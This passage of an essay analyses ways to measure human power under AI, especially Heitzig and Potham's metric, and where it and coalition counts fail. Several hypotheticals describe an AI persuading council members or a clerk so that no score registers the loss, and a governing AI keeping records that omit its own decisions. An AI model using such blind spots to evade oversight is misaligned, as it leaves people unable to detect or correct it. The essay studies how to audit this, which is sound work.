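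A measure of power that assumes a person always makes the best choice can overstate how much power she has. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands somebody a remote control for the universe without telling her what the buttons do. There is a button for everything she might want, so such a measure would rate her as immensely powerful, even though in practice she could do very little with the remote.

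Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that takes account of what people know and can work out. In its simplest form, a person's power in bits is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} p_g^2$$

where $p_g$ is the probability that she would achieve goal $g$ if she wanted it. If she can choose any of eight outcomes for certain, her power is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. Two certain outcomes are worth 1 bit, but four outcomes with a 50% chance each are worth none, because $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

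Suppose the remote control has eight buttons, each for a different outcome, and its owner may press only one. With labels, her power is 3 bits. Without them, she has a one-in-eight chance of getting what she wants, and

$$W = \log_2\left(8 \times \tfrac{1}{64}\right) = -3$$

Heitzig and Potham intend the measure as an objective for AI systems, and an AI that tried to increase it would have a reason to label its buttons and commit to responding to them predictably. This answers the objection if the AI's model of what people understand is accurate. If the AI overestimated what people understand, it would also overestimate their power.

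*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a later version from explicit axioms and combines individual scores so that gains for the least powerful people count most. With one choice of settings, two people with 3 bits each give a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, the total is the same but the score falls to about 0.9. An AI therefore could not make up for silencing the poor by giving ministers more options.

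One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms treats all goals alike, which is a serious weakness for anyone using their measure to check on a ruler. Suppose a citizen can reliably achieve 1,024 goals, which gives her 10 bits of power, and one of those goals is dismissing the AI. If she loses only that one, her power falls to about 9.9986 bits, the same as if she could no longer get her favourite ice cream. The measure also adds up power over future years, so the loss would count for more if the AI's model predicted that it would lead to others.

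The measure may also undervalue collective action. It calculates each person's chances by averaging over all the goals other people might have. If those goals vary independently, the model will almost never contain a million people who want the same policy reversed, so the possibility of a successful protest would add almost nothing to anyone's score. Counting decisive coalitions overvalues collective action, because it includes every group that could win if its members agreed, however hard it would be for them to find one another.

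### What the measures leave out

People can have a great deal of formal power that they are too afraid to use. Suppose all five human council members privately oppose an AI's proposal, and each independently dares to vote against it with probability 0.9. They defeat it 99% of the time. If that probability drops to 0.3, they defeat it only 16% of the time, but there are still ten decisive coalitions. If the AI sincerely persuades all five, they never defeat it, and the count is still ten.

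Heitzig and Potham's measure could reflect what a person loses by acting, depending on which goals it includes. A clerk might have a good chance of getting the allowance cut reversed but almost no chance of getting it reversed and keeping her job. If the AI talked her out of objecting, her score would not fall, because $p_g$ is the chance that she would achieve the goal if she wanted it. That fits Pettit's point about the contented prisoner, but it also means nobody could tell from the score that the AI had persuaded her.

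| Measure | What it needs | What it leaves out | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive coalitions | Voting rules, a list of who decides what, and a record of who chose the options | Fear, persuasion and the effort of forming a coalition | An established method for voting bodies. Audits of AI's effects were still in development in June 2026 |
| Six conditions for oversight | Laws, rulings and records of enforcement | Whether people dare to use their rights, and whether the ruler shaped their opinions | One analyst's ratings of six arrangements |
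| Range of achievable goals | A model of the world and of how people would pursue each goal | Which goals matter most, persuasion, and much collective action | Analysis of simplified situations, with real-world tests still to come |

The amount of work people hand to AI is a poor measure of how much power they have lost, though it is easier to count. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deferring to an AI as disempowering in itself, and *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost power in any important sense. The post suggests interviewing users and checking whether they can predict what the system will do. Boudreaux would track how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks it controls. RAND hopes to turn such indicators into "agency audits" of new models. The auditors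 would also need to plant errors to interpret the override rate.

### Counting coalitions under a governing AI

A governing AI would probably draft the rules and keep the records that an auditor would use to learn who decides what. A chart of human councils could therefore be accurate and still omit decisions the AI makes. An independent office could start from results instead. It could take a random sample of decisions that had already affected people, such as the housing-allowance cut, and identify the smallest group of people who could have stopped or replaced each one without the AI's help. It could then ask members of that group privately whether they had known they could do this and what they thought they would have lost by doing it.
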